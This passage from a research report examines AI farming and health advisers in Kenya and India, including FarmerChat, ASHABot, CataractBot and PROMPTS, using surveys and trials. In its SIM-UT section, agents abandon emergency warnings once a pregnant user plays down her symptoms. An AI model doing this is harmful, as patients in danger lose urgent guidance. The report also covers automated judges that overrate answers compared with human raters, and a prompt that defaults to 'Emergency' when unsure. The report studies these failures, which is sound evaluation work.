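The questions are unlike exam questions. One writer has dengue and has heard that papaya leaves help. Small trials suggest that the leaves may raise platelet counts, which dengue lowers, but nobody has shown that they prevent deaths. The danger is that a patient relies on them and delays seeing a doctor. Another writer reports that older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth, while doctors at the hospital prevent it. The World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour of birth, as the older women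 advise, so the hospital was wrong unless it had a medical reason.

The human and automated judges agreed poorly. The software gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people gave lower and much more varied scores. The two automated judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. All the judges ranked Meta's Llama 3.1 last. People preferred the Chinese model Qwen3, while GPT-4o, one of the automated judges, favoured the Indian model Sarvam-M. All these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the disagreement. That disagreement suggests that the automated checks in services such as FarmerChat and PROMPTS can pass answers that users would find incomplete or badly worded.

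The people were not necessarily right about everything. Hamna and colleagues deliberately wrote no reference answers, partly to avoid reintroducing institutional bias, and asked raters for their general impression of accuracy, which the raters found hard to judge. Someone who believes in papaya leaves could mark down a correct answer that casts doubt on them. Users have a good claim to decide whether an answer is clear and practical in their circumstances, but their ratings are only weak evidence of whether it is medically true. The researchers accept that accuracy and safety need separate ratings from experts.

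### Who speaks for the community

The 15 people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36. Eleven were women, which is unusual and welcome, but all except one had been to university and all used chatbots regularly. Their education and familiarity with chatbots probably affected the benchmark a good deal. In the Bangalore study of medical chatbots, people with less schooling were more likely to prefer the bot that over-prescribed, so a less educated group might have written different questions and rated the same answers differently.

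The researchers' instructions included sample questions, which also influenced what the writers wrote. One about snakebite led to several about rat bites, and another, about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit, may have prompted the question on papaya leaves. The number of papaya questions could therefore reflect the example rather than the remedy's popularity.

Organisations that speak for a community have views of their own. One of the five organisations wanted answers to be reassuring, even slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations also reported that health workers like short answers and that patients prefer longer, more comforting ones. Their representatives insisted that they could not stand in for users. Unlike the writers, the organisations were not paid, which favours groups that can spare a member of staff.

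The best-informed people in a village may have reasons to keep quiet. Scott admits that practical knowledge "is not democratically distributed", since guilds, certain classes and men in general often guard what they know. A midwife or healer who earns her living from her skill has little reason to share what she knows with a free chatbot. Others never get the chance to speak. A noon meeting suits a landowner better than the labourer working in his field, and a woman may say nothing in front of her mother-in-law. Dennison and colleagues found that none of the eight projects they studied had given any attention to cultural, caste or identity bias, because they lacked time and money.

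Builders can do better at modest cost by paying people for their time, meeting women and labourers separately, and publishing who took part. They can also learn from the questions a service already receives, which come from people who would never attend a workshop. Hamna and colleagues took 260 questions from a working chatbot's logs and had workers adapt them into each language. These questions were often more urgent than those written on request, but many made little sense outside the original conversation, so the researchers left the whole set out of the evaluation. Logs also miss people who have no phone or who gave up after the system misheard them, so builders need to visit some people who don't use the service.

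## What happens when farming advisers meet their users

Farmers who use AI advisers mostly say they like them. In early 2025 the survey company 60 Decibels questioned 800 farmers and 20 extension workers who had used advisers from the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), according to BMZ Digital's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*. AIEP is a $4 million Gates Foundation project in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and FarmerChat is one of its five advisers. 60 Decibels asked users how likely they were to recommend the service, from 0 to 10. The advisers' average net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less, was 60. Other digital farming services scored 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

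Collis and colleagues report that, in the same survey, half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they lacked the inputs or the money. A third of all the farmers surveyed said the information was not always easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. The project was meant for women and for people with little literacy or experience of digital tools. Women made up 38% of the sample, but 30% of the farmers had a degree or other higher qualification, so the survey probably understates the difficulties of the people the project was for.

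Some of these problems may be signs of misalignment with users, a persistent gap between what an adviser is built to do and what would serve them. Others are ordinary faults. In one AIEP adviser, the software turned a Hindi speaker's "mushroom" into a similar-sounding word, translated that as "mosquitoes" and searched for the wrong thing. Nobody intended this, and the team could fix it without changing its goals. But an adviser that recommends a treatment most users can't afford may be working as its builders intended. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the problem would remain if every technical fault were repaired.

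| Sign | What else could explain it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers don't follow the advice | It isn't the right season yet, or they know better | Ask again after planting, and check prices and stock in local shops |
| Answers don't fit the question | Speech recognition or translation failed | Type the same question in clear English and compare the answers |
| People stop using the service | The season ended, or mobile data costs too much | Give free data to users picked at random, and phone those who left |
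| Users need workarounds | They are new to chatbots | Follow the same people for months and see whether the extra work shrinks |
| Users follow advice without checking it | It is nearly always right | Compare how often they follow good and bad answers |
| Whole groups never use it | They have no phone, or have better advice already | Survey every kind of household in the area, including non-users |

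### Advice that farmers don't follow

The best evidence on what farmers do with the advice comes from 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). Digital Green supplied a list of people who had used FarmerChat at least once since January 2025, and interviewers phoned 450 Kenyans picked at random from it that July and August. Half of the 450 had been to university or a polytechnic.

Seven in ten users surveyed said they had applied some of FarmerChat's advice in the previous 30 days. Of the 137 who hadn't, 71% said they planned to do so later, 19% said they were short of money and 7% said they couldn't get the materials. At most 26% therefore cited money or materials, compared with half in the AIEP survey. The Kenyan users may have been better off, or some may have said they planned to apply the advice to avoid admitting they couldn't afford to. Some were certainly waiting for the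 right season, since a farmer who asks in July which maize to plant can't use the answer until the next rains.

A missing product is often easy to deal with. Rural 21 reports that farmers sometimes can't find the exact brand of fertiliser that FarmerChat names, and an adviser could list substitutes. Advising a farmer who is short of cash is harder, because the honest answer may be a cheaper treatment that works less well. If the funder counts how many farmers adopt the recommended practice, the adviser's builder has little reason to offer that cheaper treatment.

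60 Decibels' interviewers also reminded each farmer of a recent question to FarmerChat and asked what she had done about it. The interviewers didn't know what the app had answered, and analysts later compared each farmer's account with the recorded answer. About two-thirds of the farmers said they had acted. Of these, 39% described actions that matched the advice completely, 41% in part, and 20% not at all. One farmer whom FarmerChat had advised to rear black soldier flies had bought pesticide instead.

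The company's public summary is titled *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, but by its own figures, 49% of the 450 did something that at least partly matched the advice, and only about a quarter followed it completely. A partial match isn't necessarily a failure, since someone who gives her chickens the recommended supplement but not the recommended greens may have no greens. A complete match doesn't prove that the advice made a difference either, because a farmer who was already going to buy the recommended fertiliser would count as a success. To find out whether the advice made a difference, researchers would need a comparison group without the app.

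### Answers that don't fit

In its first year in Kenya, FarmerChat left about a quarter of questions unanswered (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024, *Farmer.Chat*). Of these, 23% had nothing to do with farming and 11% concerned crops that the service didn't cover. The other 66%, roughly one in six of all questions asked, were farming questions on which the knowledge base had too little information.

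Any new service has gaps, and Digital Green has been filling them. The gaps are a sign of misalignment if the builder fills them in an order that suits someone other than the users. Nearly half of the Kenyan questions were about dairy cows and chickens. If a ministry worried about the grain supply had the maize documents finished first, the livestock gaps would last longer, which would be visible in the logs.

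Language faults can also persist for non-technical reasons. Digital Green and two partners trained a speech recogniser for Kikuyu on recordings from more than 500 farmers, and it was the best available at the time. But when they fed its output to translation software, much of the meaning was lost. Kikuyu has no standard spelling, and the translation changed substantially depending on which mark the recogniser put over certain vowels. Testing each stage separately exposed the weak point. Collis and colleagues warn that companies may underinvest in such languages because they have little commercial value. An accidental fault like this can become misalignment if nobody with the money to fix it has a reason to do so.

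Other answers are too vague to use. Singh and colleagues, who trained the Bihar model, contrast "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an instruction to apply 120 kilos of urea per hectare, 21 and 45 days after transplanting rice. But more detail doesn't suit everyone. In the Kenyan phone survey, 15% of men and 4% of women asked for more in-depth answers, while 10% of men and 18% of women asked for simpler language. An adviser that writes for the average user will disappoint both groups, but it could ask each user which they prefer.

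### Why people stop using a service

Many people sign up for digital farming services and get little from them. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, cite a survey in which 56% of Kenyan farmers used such a service, but only about 27% of registered users were "meaningful users". They put the share of active users across sub-Saharan Africa at about 5%.

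60 Decibels, which devised the measure of meaningful use, bases it on three of the farmer's opinions: whether she would strongly recommend the service, whether it met most of her needs, and whether it gave her a much better season. The measure doesn't include how often she uses the service, although Collis, Kinyua and colleagues describe meaningful use as repeated use over a long period with perceived benefits. By this measure, 61% of FarmerChat's Kenyan users were meaningful users. The comparison with 27% may favour FarmerChat, because its survey excluded anyone who stopped using it before January.

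Usage is also very uneven. In the 2024 figures, 35% of Kenyan users asked nearly 80% of the questions. There were 225,500 questions from 8,805 people, so the heavy users asked almost 60 each and the rest about eight. Many of the heavy users were probably extension officers and "lead farmers" who asked on behalf of others. A farmer with one sick cow may need to ask only eight questions. Questions about pests peaked in March and April, during the growing season, and some people told the researchers they had used the chatbot less because they had moved house or gone back to studying. A fall in messages in June therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the advice was bad.

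Sometimes the advice is sound but people can't read it in the form they get it. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a trial on two farms with soil sensors. Workers hardly used the dashboard that showed the readings. One said the numbers seemed random and that he would rather rely on his own knowledge. When the developers delivered the same kind of information as advice through a WhatsApp chatbot in the workers' language, the workers used it steadily, at two or three exchanges a day. An observer who saw only the dashboard's records might have concluded that the workers didn't want advice from sensors. The trial was tiny, though, and the chatbot added recommendations as well as a better interface.

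The cost of data matters too, but perhaps less than one would expect. FarmerChat is free, but it uses mobile data, which is expensive in Kenya. Digital Green arranged for customers of the phone company Safaricom to use it without paying for data. *Beyond the Chat*, an article from CGAP, which works on financial services for the poor, reports that these customers sent nearly 1.2 times as many messages as other users and stayed engaged 1.3 times as long. Safaricom's customers may have differed from other users in other ways. Even if free data caused the whole difference, a rise of nearly 20% in messages suggests that most light users had other reasons for using the app so little.

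### The work that users do to make AI fit

When a system fits badly, the people who don't give up have to do extra work. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) call this burden "alignment debt" in *Alignment Debt*. They asked 411 people in Kenya and Nigeria who used AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, what challenges or concerns they had, and sorted the complaints of 385 of them into four types.

| Type of burden | Typical complaints | Share of users |
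|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | It misunderstands my accent or language; it lacks cultural awareness | 52% |
| Infrastructural | It needs a stronger signal; it takes too long to load | 43% |
| Epistemic (to do with knowledge) | It gives wrong answers; it doesn't list its sources | 34% |
| Interaction | I struggle to write prompts or make it understand me | 14% |

About 85% of the 411 people checked answers elsewhere, usually on Google. Among those with epistemic complaints, 92% checked, compared with 81% of the others. People who complained about their connection were slightly less likely to check than people who didn't, possibly because checking also requires a connection, but the difference could be due to chance.

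The idea is useful because it draws attention to burdens on users that don't show up in usage figures. A woman who asks the same question three times, in English because the system doesn't follow her Swahili, appears in the logs as an engaged user. However, the study is weak as a diagnosis because it counts slow connections and wrong answers as forms of misalignment, when an investigator needs to separate them from it. It also counts types of complaint, not the hours or money people spend. Its respondents weren't typical farmers. Most came through social media, 95% were under 35, and 85% had been to college or university. A farmer who left school at 12 probably has more trouble with the same tools, and she is less able to check the answer on Google.

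Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues had a language model score more than 20,000 FarmerChat questions for clarity. Among the busiest 5% of users, 53% of questions were clear, while the most common rating for everyone else's questions was "somewhat clear". Average clarity also rose slightly over time, which the researchers attribute to learning. But people who couldn't make themselves understood may have given up, leaving the clearer writers. Scores for the same users over several months would show whether individuals improved. FarmerChat also suggests follow-up questions, which save users some of the work of writing their own and accounted for over 45% of all interactions at busy times.

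### Trusting the answer

In the Kenyan phone survey, 82% of users called FarmerChat's recommendations very trustworthy and nearly all the rest called them somewhat trustworthy. One man said he no longer went around asking people for farming advice. In the 2024 study, a lead farmer in Meru county said the answers were "100% correct".

Farmers don't always believe what the app tells them. Other lead farmers in the same study tried the advice on a small part of their own land before passing it on, which is about the best check a farmer can make. Another user asked the agrovet, a weaker check because an agrovet is a farm shop with its own products to sell. High trust might also be justified if the answers are nearly always right.

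Still, there are reasons for concern. 83% of the Kenyan users had never used a service like FarmerChat before, and these newcomers reported fewer problems than users who could compare it with another service. Users also trusted information more when they knew it came from the agriculture ministry or another official source, although official approval doesn't show that the advice suits their field.

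60 Decibels already had most of what it needed to test for blind reliance. It held each farmer's last three questions, the app's answers and her account of what she did. Agronomists could have marked each answer as sound or unsound. If farmers acted on the unsound answers as often as the sound ones, they were trusting the app blindly rather than using their own judgement. Nobody would need to plant errors, because any large set of real answers will contain some. Developers can also make it easier for farmers to act on their doubts. The app that Li and colleagues tested in Ghana has a button for calling the officer who checked the advice.

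### Women, and the people the figures leave out

Women who use FarmerChat seem to benefit from it at least as much as men do. CGAP reports that women across Kenya, India and Nigeria sent an average of 11.41 messages each, against 9.75 for men. In the Kenyan phone survey, women's net promoter score was 75, compared with 57 for men, and 90% of women called the advice very trustworthy, against 79% of men.

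The women liked the service more than the men did, although fewer of them found all of the information easy to understand (58%, compared with 66% of the men). This may be because Digital Green ran training sessions for women, and 42% of the women had first heard of FarmerChat through training, compared with 15% of the men. The women may also have expected less, since fewer of them had used anything similar before. Comparing trained women with trained men would help to separate the effect of the sessions from that of low expectations.

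All of these figures cover only women who use the app. In the 2024 data, 4,076 of the 8,805 Kenyan users were women, or 46%. In the 2025 survey, women were 28% of a random sample. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but if the share of women did fall, recruitment could explain it. About a third of the men in the survey had heard of FarmerChat through social media, compared with 6% of the women. If Digital Green relied more on online advertising and less on village meetings, its user numbers would grow while the share of women shrank, and average messages per woman could stay high throughout.

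About 42% of Kenyan women have access to a smartphone, compared with 50% of men. The AIEP teams found ordinary telephone lines indispensable for reaching women and older people, but Digital Green moved its service to an Android app because pictures and menus help beginners. In the Kenyan survey, 80% of users named typed questions among the most useful features and only 19% named voice. This is more likely because the survey reached few people who can't read than because farmers don't care for voice.

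The underlying language models may also treat women's questions badly. Researchers from the International Food Policy Research Institute and the International Rice Research Institute put questions about women in Indian agriculture to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked for replies suited to WhatsApp. Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo, in *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, report three biases:

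- *Stereotypes.* Models tended to present women as planners and carers and to associate men with heavy work.
- *Obstacles left out.* Models often told women that they "can" get land and inputs. In rural Indian households that own land, women are barely 14% of the landowners.
- *Outdated roles.* Models rarely recognised that in states such as Bihar, where many men have left to find work, women now run some of the farms.

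When asked how to reduce women's workload, three of the models mostly suggested manual tools such as hand weeders. Magalhaes and colleagues would have preferred power weeders and motorised sprayers. They may be right, but a hand weeder could also be the better answer for a woman with very little money. To check whether the advice reflects a stereotype or a sensible concern about cost, a tester could ask the same question as a man and as a woman, with the same land and budget, and see whether the models suggest machines only to the man.

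The models are now old, and the researchers recorded only their first replies. The test also can't show how a finished service behaves, because the service's documents and system prompt may correct these biases or add to them. The second bias is the most likely to matter in practice. For example, an adviser that tells a woman to apply for a loan, without mentioning that the bank may require a land title that is in her husband's name, has given her advice she can't follow.

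### Whose success the trials measure

Unlike surveys of users, trials can show what would have happened without the adviser. But their results depend on what the researchers choose to measure, and each common measure suits some parties better than others.

| Measure | Who most needs it to rise | How it can rise while the farmer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The builder | Confusing answers make people ask again |
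| Adoption of recommended practices | The planner who chose the practices | The practice costs more than it earns |
| Yield | A ministry responsible for food supply | The extra crop doesn't pay for the inputs |
| Income after costs | The household | The average rises, but a bad season ruins some families, or the wife does more unpaid work |
| Confidence in deciding | The farmer, if the advice is sound | She becomes more confident in a bad decision |

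The best-developed test of engagement comes from Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that helps governments send farming advice by phone. It works with the Coffee Board of India, a government body, on a service for coffee growers in the state of Karnataka. PxD's *AI in Digital Advisory Generation* describes PaddyAI, an assistant that drafts advice, guided by agronomists, and turns it into recorded calls in Kannada, so farmers don't need a smartphone. PxD randomly assigned farmers to three groups. The first heard advice written and recorded by people, the second heard AI-written advice in an AI voice, and the third heard AI-written advice in a human voice. Everyone got one call a week for several months.

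The main outcome was the proportion of each call that farmers listened to. PxD used a non-inferiority test, which checks that the AI versions did no worse than the human one by more than a small margin. In the preliminary results the AI versions passed, and engagement was slightly higher. PxD can therefore use AI to produce many more versions of the advice without making farmers hang up. But listening time is very weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Farmers may listen just as long to a call that recommends the wrong dose, and a call that makes its point in the first ten seconds could score badly. The test is still a reasonable first step, since advice can't help farmers who don't hear it. Next, PxD plans to test advice tailored to each farmer's preferences and weather.

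Older forms of digital advice have a better record on outcomes that matter to farmers. According to PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report*, 13 of the 15 trials in its registry that compared digital advice with none found clear benefits. In Odisha, farmers who got the advice harvested up to 9% more than others during weather shocks, and had 21% less severe crop loss. But PxD counts a trial as a success if it improved knowledge, adoption or productivity, so better knowledge alone is enough. These results make it plausible that chatbots can help too, but don't show that they do.

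The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* makes much bigger claims, crediting Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp service in seven African countries, with yields 1.6 times as high and profits up to 4.7 times as high. Profit is the right thing to measure, but "up to" describes the best case. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues give a similar figure for yields, from a comparison of farmers who used the service with farmers who didn't. People who seek out a fertiliser plan probably already have more cash and more interest in farming, so this comparison can't show how much of any increase in yields or profits came from the advice.

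Two large trials of FarmerChat should give better answers. Abate (2025) registered one, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, in 600 villages in Kenya's Nakuru County, with about 3,000 participants. Researchers randomly divided the villages into four groups of 150. One gets FarmerChat, another gets a video of a local farmer meant to raise people's ambitions, a third gets both and the last gets neither. This lets the researchers compare all 300 villages that have the app with the 300 that don't, and test the video in the same trial. According to the AEA RCT Registry, in April 2026 they added a comparison among the villages with the app. In 100 of them, Digital Green will sign up more farmers, and in another 100, users will meet to share their experiences and give Digital Green feedback.

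The researchers will judge the app mainly on its primary outcomes, which are the use of advisory services, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions. Yields, income and food security are secondary, for the practical reason that incomes vary so much from farm to farm that a real effect is hard to detect. But the trial could then succeed on its main measures even if farmers ended up no richer. The Nigerian trial of risk-aware advice, by contrast, has gross margin among its primary outcomes.

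The second trial, described in the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), covers 317 villages in the Oromia region, with about 2,600 farming households and 317 extension agents. In 106 villages, agents learn to use FarmerChat. In another 106, agents also encourage farmers with mobile phones to use it themselves. The remaining 105 are the comparison group. If the first two groups do equally well, governments could concentrate on equipping agents, who also reach people without phones. The primary outcomes include engagement, knowledge, confidence in decisions, adoption and productivity.

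The Ethiopian researchers calculated that, for their trial to detect a change reliably, fertiliser use would have to rise by at least 3.5 percentage points, from 45%, and farm revenue by at least about 21%. The fertiliser figure looks optimistic, because they equate it with 0.17 standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no question would be more than eight points. A true gain of 10% in revenue, which would matter a great deal to a poor household, could easily go undetected. Revenue also leaves out what farmers spent on fertiliser, so the researchers might find that farmers bought more of it without learning whether they gained.

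Both trials measure something like confidence, which needs careful interpretation. In the Kenyan phone survey, 85% of the farmers who had applied all of FarmerChat's advice said they had become much more confident in their decisions, as did 79% of those who had applied none of it. Having an adviser to consult may be reassuring in itself, which has some value. But if confidence rises almost as much in people who don't apply the advice, it is a poor guide to whether the advice is good. Researchers could instead ask farmers to predict the result of a decision, then check the prediction after harvest.

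Neither FarmerChat trial has published results, so nobody yet knows whether the app raises its users' yields or incomes. The Kenyan trial runs until March 2027 and the Ethiopian one until January 2028.

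## What happens when health advisers meet their users

A farmer can usually wait a day for an answer about a pest, and a few weeks later she can see whether the treatment worked. A woman who starts bleeding 18 weeks into a pregnancy may not be able to wait that long. If she stays at home and the bleeding stops, she won't know whether the advice was good or she was just lucky. Many health questions are also embarrassing or risky to ask. Clinical protocols, the standard rules that health workers follow, often allow only one answer where a farming guide would allow several. The person asking is often a health worker, who may pass on only part of the answer or earn a payment when the patient accepts a particular treatment.

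For these reasons, most health services involve people at some point. In PROMPTS, the Kenyan text-message service, people take over the risky messages. ASHABot forwards questions it can't answer to local experts, and hospital staff check CataractBot's answers. How well each arrangement works depends largely on whether those people have the time and a reason to reply.

### PROMPTS: a human desk for urgent messages

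PROMPTS began as a checklist that community health workers went through with new mothers at home. Home visits took more staff than were available, so PROMPTS became a text-message service. According to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*, the messages covered both what mothers in focus groups felt they needed to know after giving birth and what health workers considered important.

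The software that sorts messages by urgency answers routine questions automatically and sends the rest to trained clinical staff, who work around the clock. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, report that the software answers about 86% of messages and that staff reply to high-priority ones in under a minute. Dennison and colleagues write that the service now uses a language model for non-medical questions and sends medical ones to people. In Hausa, a newer language for the service, staff checked the model's answers until the developers had confidence in it. The sorting has to be accurate, because a woman whose message the software wrongly labels as routine never reaches a nurse.

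Vatsa and colleagues tested the whole service in 40 health facilities in eight Kenyan counties, nearly all government-owned. At a randomly chosen half, interviewers invited pregnant women to enrol in the service, and about 85% did. Interviewers phoned women from both groups of facilities late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. Of the 6,139 women who joined the study, about nine in ten completed the second interview.

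The researchers combined the answers into six scores. The PROMPTS group scored higher on five of them: knowledge, preparation for birth, routine visits, newborn care, and the care mothers received after birth. The gains were between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations. A gain of 0.08 would move a typical woman from the middle of the comparison group to about its 53rd percentile. The effect is small, but worthwhile if a service can deliver it cheaply to the 750,000 women who had already enrolled.

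The sixth score, which measured whether women sought care for danger signs, showed no clear improvement, though a fast human desk should matter most for this outcome. The result is compatible with anything from no effect to a gain as large as the others, and most pregnancies involve no emergency, so it doesn't show that the desk fails. The trial also couldn't separate the desk from the reminders, and it relied on what women told interviewers. It ended in August 2022, and Dennison and colleagues date the language-model version to 2023, so it isn't evidence about a language model's answers.

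The six scores mostly reflect what a health ministry wants women to know and do. Most mothers would want the same things, and the score for care after birth measures what clinics did for them. But none of the six covers what extra visits cost a woman or whether the desk answered her question. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, which reports a trial of a forerunner of PROMPTS, counted the uptake of family planning as a success. A rise in uptake could mean more women got the contraception they wanted, or more gave in to advice.

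### ASHABot: experts who rarely reply

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. They are local women with a few weeks' initial training whom the government pays by the task. Auxiliary nurse-midwives, who have 18 months' training, supervise them. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, gave the chatbot to 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan for 107 days. It handles a question in up to five steps:

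1. The ASHA types a question, records one or taps one that the chatbot suggests.
2. The system searches government guidelines and training manuals, and GPT-4 writes an answer from what it finds.
3. If the search finds no answer, the chatbot tells her so and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives.
4. The model combines their replies and sends her the result once at least three of them agree.
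5. A doctor decides whether to add the new answer to the knowledge base.

The first two steps worked well. The chatbot answered about five in six of the 1,612 clinical questions. Before the launch, two doctors had checked samples of its answers and rated them 94% and 85% accurate. The later steps hardly worked. Of the 264 questions that ASHABot forwarded, only 19 got an agreed answer, after 59 hours on average. The nurse-midwives got nothing for replying, and some didn't want a record of what they didn't know. Others needed to ask a follow-up question first, which the system didn't allow. When one ASHA asked how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, a nurse-midwife ignored the question because the answer depends on the pregnancy.

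In an earlier pilot, the chatbot answered nine of 374 test questions wrongly, and three of those errors came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. Doctors settled the correct answers, and the team set the chatbot to prefer their corrections. If the state had required the chatbot to follow the documents exactly, those three errors would have remained.

ASHAs tended to trust the chatbot over their supervisors, partly because its introductory messages named Rajasthan's health ministry. The most active user was an exception. When ASHABot recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, she checked with her nurse-midwife, who told her to keep recommending them at night after food. Ramjee and colleagues treat this as wrong human advice overriding a correct answer. But iron taken without food gives some people an upset stomach, and a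 woman may benefit more from taking it after food than from giving it up.

The early enthusiasm may not have lasted. ASHABot had about 5,000 users by mid-2025, according to Dennison and colleagues. But *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan, of whom 19 had heard of ASHABot and none had used it in the past month. One blamed her workload, which includes a lot of digital reporting, and another blamed the cost of using WhatsApp. In the 2024 trial, a field worker had phoned participants regularly to encourage them.

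### CataractBot: an answer first, a doctor later

CataractBot answers questions from cataract patients and their relatives at an eye hospital in Bangalore. In *CataractBot* (2024), the first study of the service, users said they trusted it because hospital staff verified its answers. Dennison and colleagues describe doctors reviewing every message before the patient sees it. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 24-week deployment in which the patient saw the answer before it was reviewed.

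The chatbot replied in about nine seconds and marked its answer as unverified. The patient's surgeon then received the question and the answer, and had to say whether the answer was accurate and complete. If it wasn't, the patient got a message to wait for a correction, which the surgeon typed and the software worked into a new answer. A second doctor also received any question that had waited three hours. Checks took 160 minutes on average, so a patient who asked whether to take a tablet that evening might act before a doctor had checked the answer.

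The 318 users sent 1,992 messages. Doctors approved about 85% of the medical answers, and performance improved as a senior surgeon added corrections to the knowledge base. Approval meant only that one doctor agreed. One surgeon approved an answer that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions went into the knowledge base, and the chatbot then told some patients ten days, some two weeks, and some "10-14 days". Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the knowledge base. That makes sense, since the surgeon who operated will have to treat any complication.

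Users most often asked when the surgery would take place, which the chatbot couldn't answer because it had no access to patients' records. One relative asked when to come to the hospital, got no answer, and tapped nine suggested questions trying to find it. Staff left a quarter of the practical questions unchecked, compared with 1% of the medical ones. The researchers think one reason is that an answer about one patient's appointment can't go into the knowledge base and save work later.

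| Service | When a person steps in | Typical wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | Before a medical or urgent answer goes out | Under a minute for the most urgent | The software may label an emergency as routine |
| ASHABot | After the software finds no answer | 59 hours, when an answer comes at all | Most forwarded questions get no agreed answer |
| CataractBot | After the user has seen the answer | 2 hours 40 minutes | The user may act on an unchecked answer |

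A delay matters less with CataractBot than with ASHABot because cataract surgery happens on a planned date, while an ASHA often has the patient in front of her. CataractBot's doctors are also responsible for the people who ask the questions, whereas ASHABot's nurse-midwives were answering questions about patients they might never meet.

### What health workers tell their patients

Even an ASHA with a correct answer may not deal with what worries the patient. Sehgal and colleagues tested this with unannounced phone calls. A member of a local non-profit handed each of the 20 ASHAs a phone and said a woman needed advice. The caller was an actor with a script, and the researchers asked for consent afterwards. In half the calls, the actor played a woman who had a nine-month-old daughter and was nervous about Antara, a contraceptive injection. In the other half, the woman had four daughters and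 a family that wanted a son.

Most of the ASHAs left the caller's concerns unaddressed. When she asked who would support her in old age without a son, one ASHA replied that another pregnancy would be risky, which the caller hadn't disputed. When she asked for help persuading her husband and mother-in-law, another promised to explain things to them but didn't say how or when. Estimates of recovery time after sterilisation ranged from eight days to two months, and nobody suggested checking with a clinician. In 15 of the 20 calls, the ASHA left the caller to deal with the problem alone. ASHAs may respond differently to an unexpected call from a stranger than they would on a home visit, and in interviews they described more patient work over many visits. Still, the calls suggest that a chatbot that just supplies more health facts would help with only part of the problem.

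It could help with honesty, though. Some ASHAs told the caller that Antara would cause her no trouble, although it often disrupts periods. In the ASHABot study, one ASHA had two patients who feared that the injection would make them infertile. She showed them the chatbot's answer that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that there was no risk of infertility. Both came for the injection the next morning, having heard more of the truth than Sehgal's caller often did. A woman who wants another child soon should also hear that fertility can take months to return after the last injection.

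Sehgal and colleagues judge such conversations by whether the woman could make her own informed choice, including refusal. They apply the same standard to their training chatbot, which plays a reluctant patient. Of the 16 who completed a conversation with it, 14 commented favourably on its realism or ease of use. If the software scored trainees on whether the imaginary patient agreed, it would train them to apply pressure. The researchers instead propose feedback that describes the exchange, such as pointing out that the patient mentioned housework and the trainee answered with pregnancy risks. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves real visits.

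### Patients who play down their symptoms

An adviser can also agree too readily with the patient. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp agents: a hearing adviser in South Africa, a diabetes coach for women in Kenya and a screening service for a breathing programme in India. Private organisations run all three, but a state service built on the same models could fail in the same way.

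The researchers had a language model play the users over more than 5,000 turns of conversation. Local staff checked the invented characters against real chats. The simulated users mixed languages, gave vague answers and had practical problems such as having no money or having to work a shift. A language model also judged the conversations, and clinicians reviewed the findings.

The agents usually recognised an emergency at first, but backed off when the user played it down without adding any new medical facts. One simulated woman, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less. After she remarked that babies sleep a lot, the agent agreed that a couple of small movements could be normal. The Kenyan agent initially stood by its warning in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after the developers revised it.

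Better instructions to the model fixed only some of the failures. Others came from the software around it, which decided where each message went. In one test, the agent raised a concern about high blood pressure after a birth, and the software closed the conversation after the user replied politely. In another, it flagged a case for a clinician and returned the user to the main menu, so her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of a person. Someone who checked only the model's answers could have missed both faults.

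The improvement figures need some caution. The lead authors work for the company behind the test, and several others work for the organisations that run the agents. The same model played the users and judged the results, and the scenarios changed between rounds. But the failures are easy to recognise in the transcripts. Ordinary user ratings would probably miss these failures, because people tend to rate answers higher when the answers agree with them.

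Mittal and colleagues count worry about a wasted trip, or a partner who is still at work, as ways of playing down a symptom. Neither makes bleeding less dangerous, so the agent was right not to change its judgement of the risk. But both affect whether the woman can get to a hospital. The revised Kenyan agent handled one such case well when it suggested that she call a neighbour, a relative or a taxi.

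The agent also held to its warning about the baby's movements when the woman said her midwife disagreed. That was defensible for a symptom this serious, since the agent couldn't tell what the midwife had checked. But holding to a warning over a midwife's objection would be dangerous as a general rule, because a midwife who has examined a patient usually knows more than a chatbot.

### When the protocol says only "go to the clinic"

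Caution has drawbacks too. *Script Gap* (2025) tests language models on messages from Indian mothers and carers. Its prompt instructs the model to choose "Emergency" whenever it is unsure whether a message describes an emergency or contains too little information. Who bears the burden of false alarms depends on what happens after the model chooses "Emergency".

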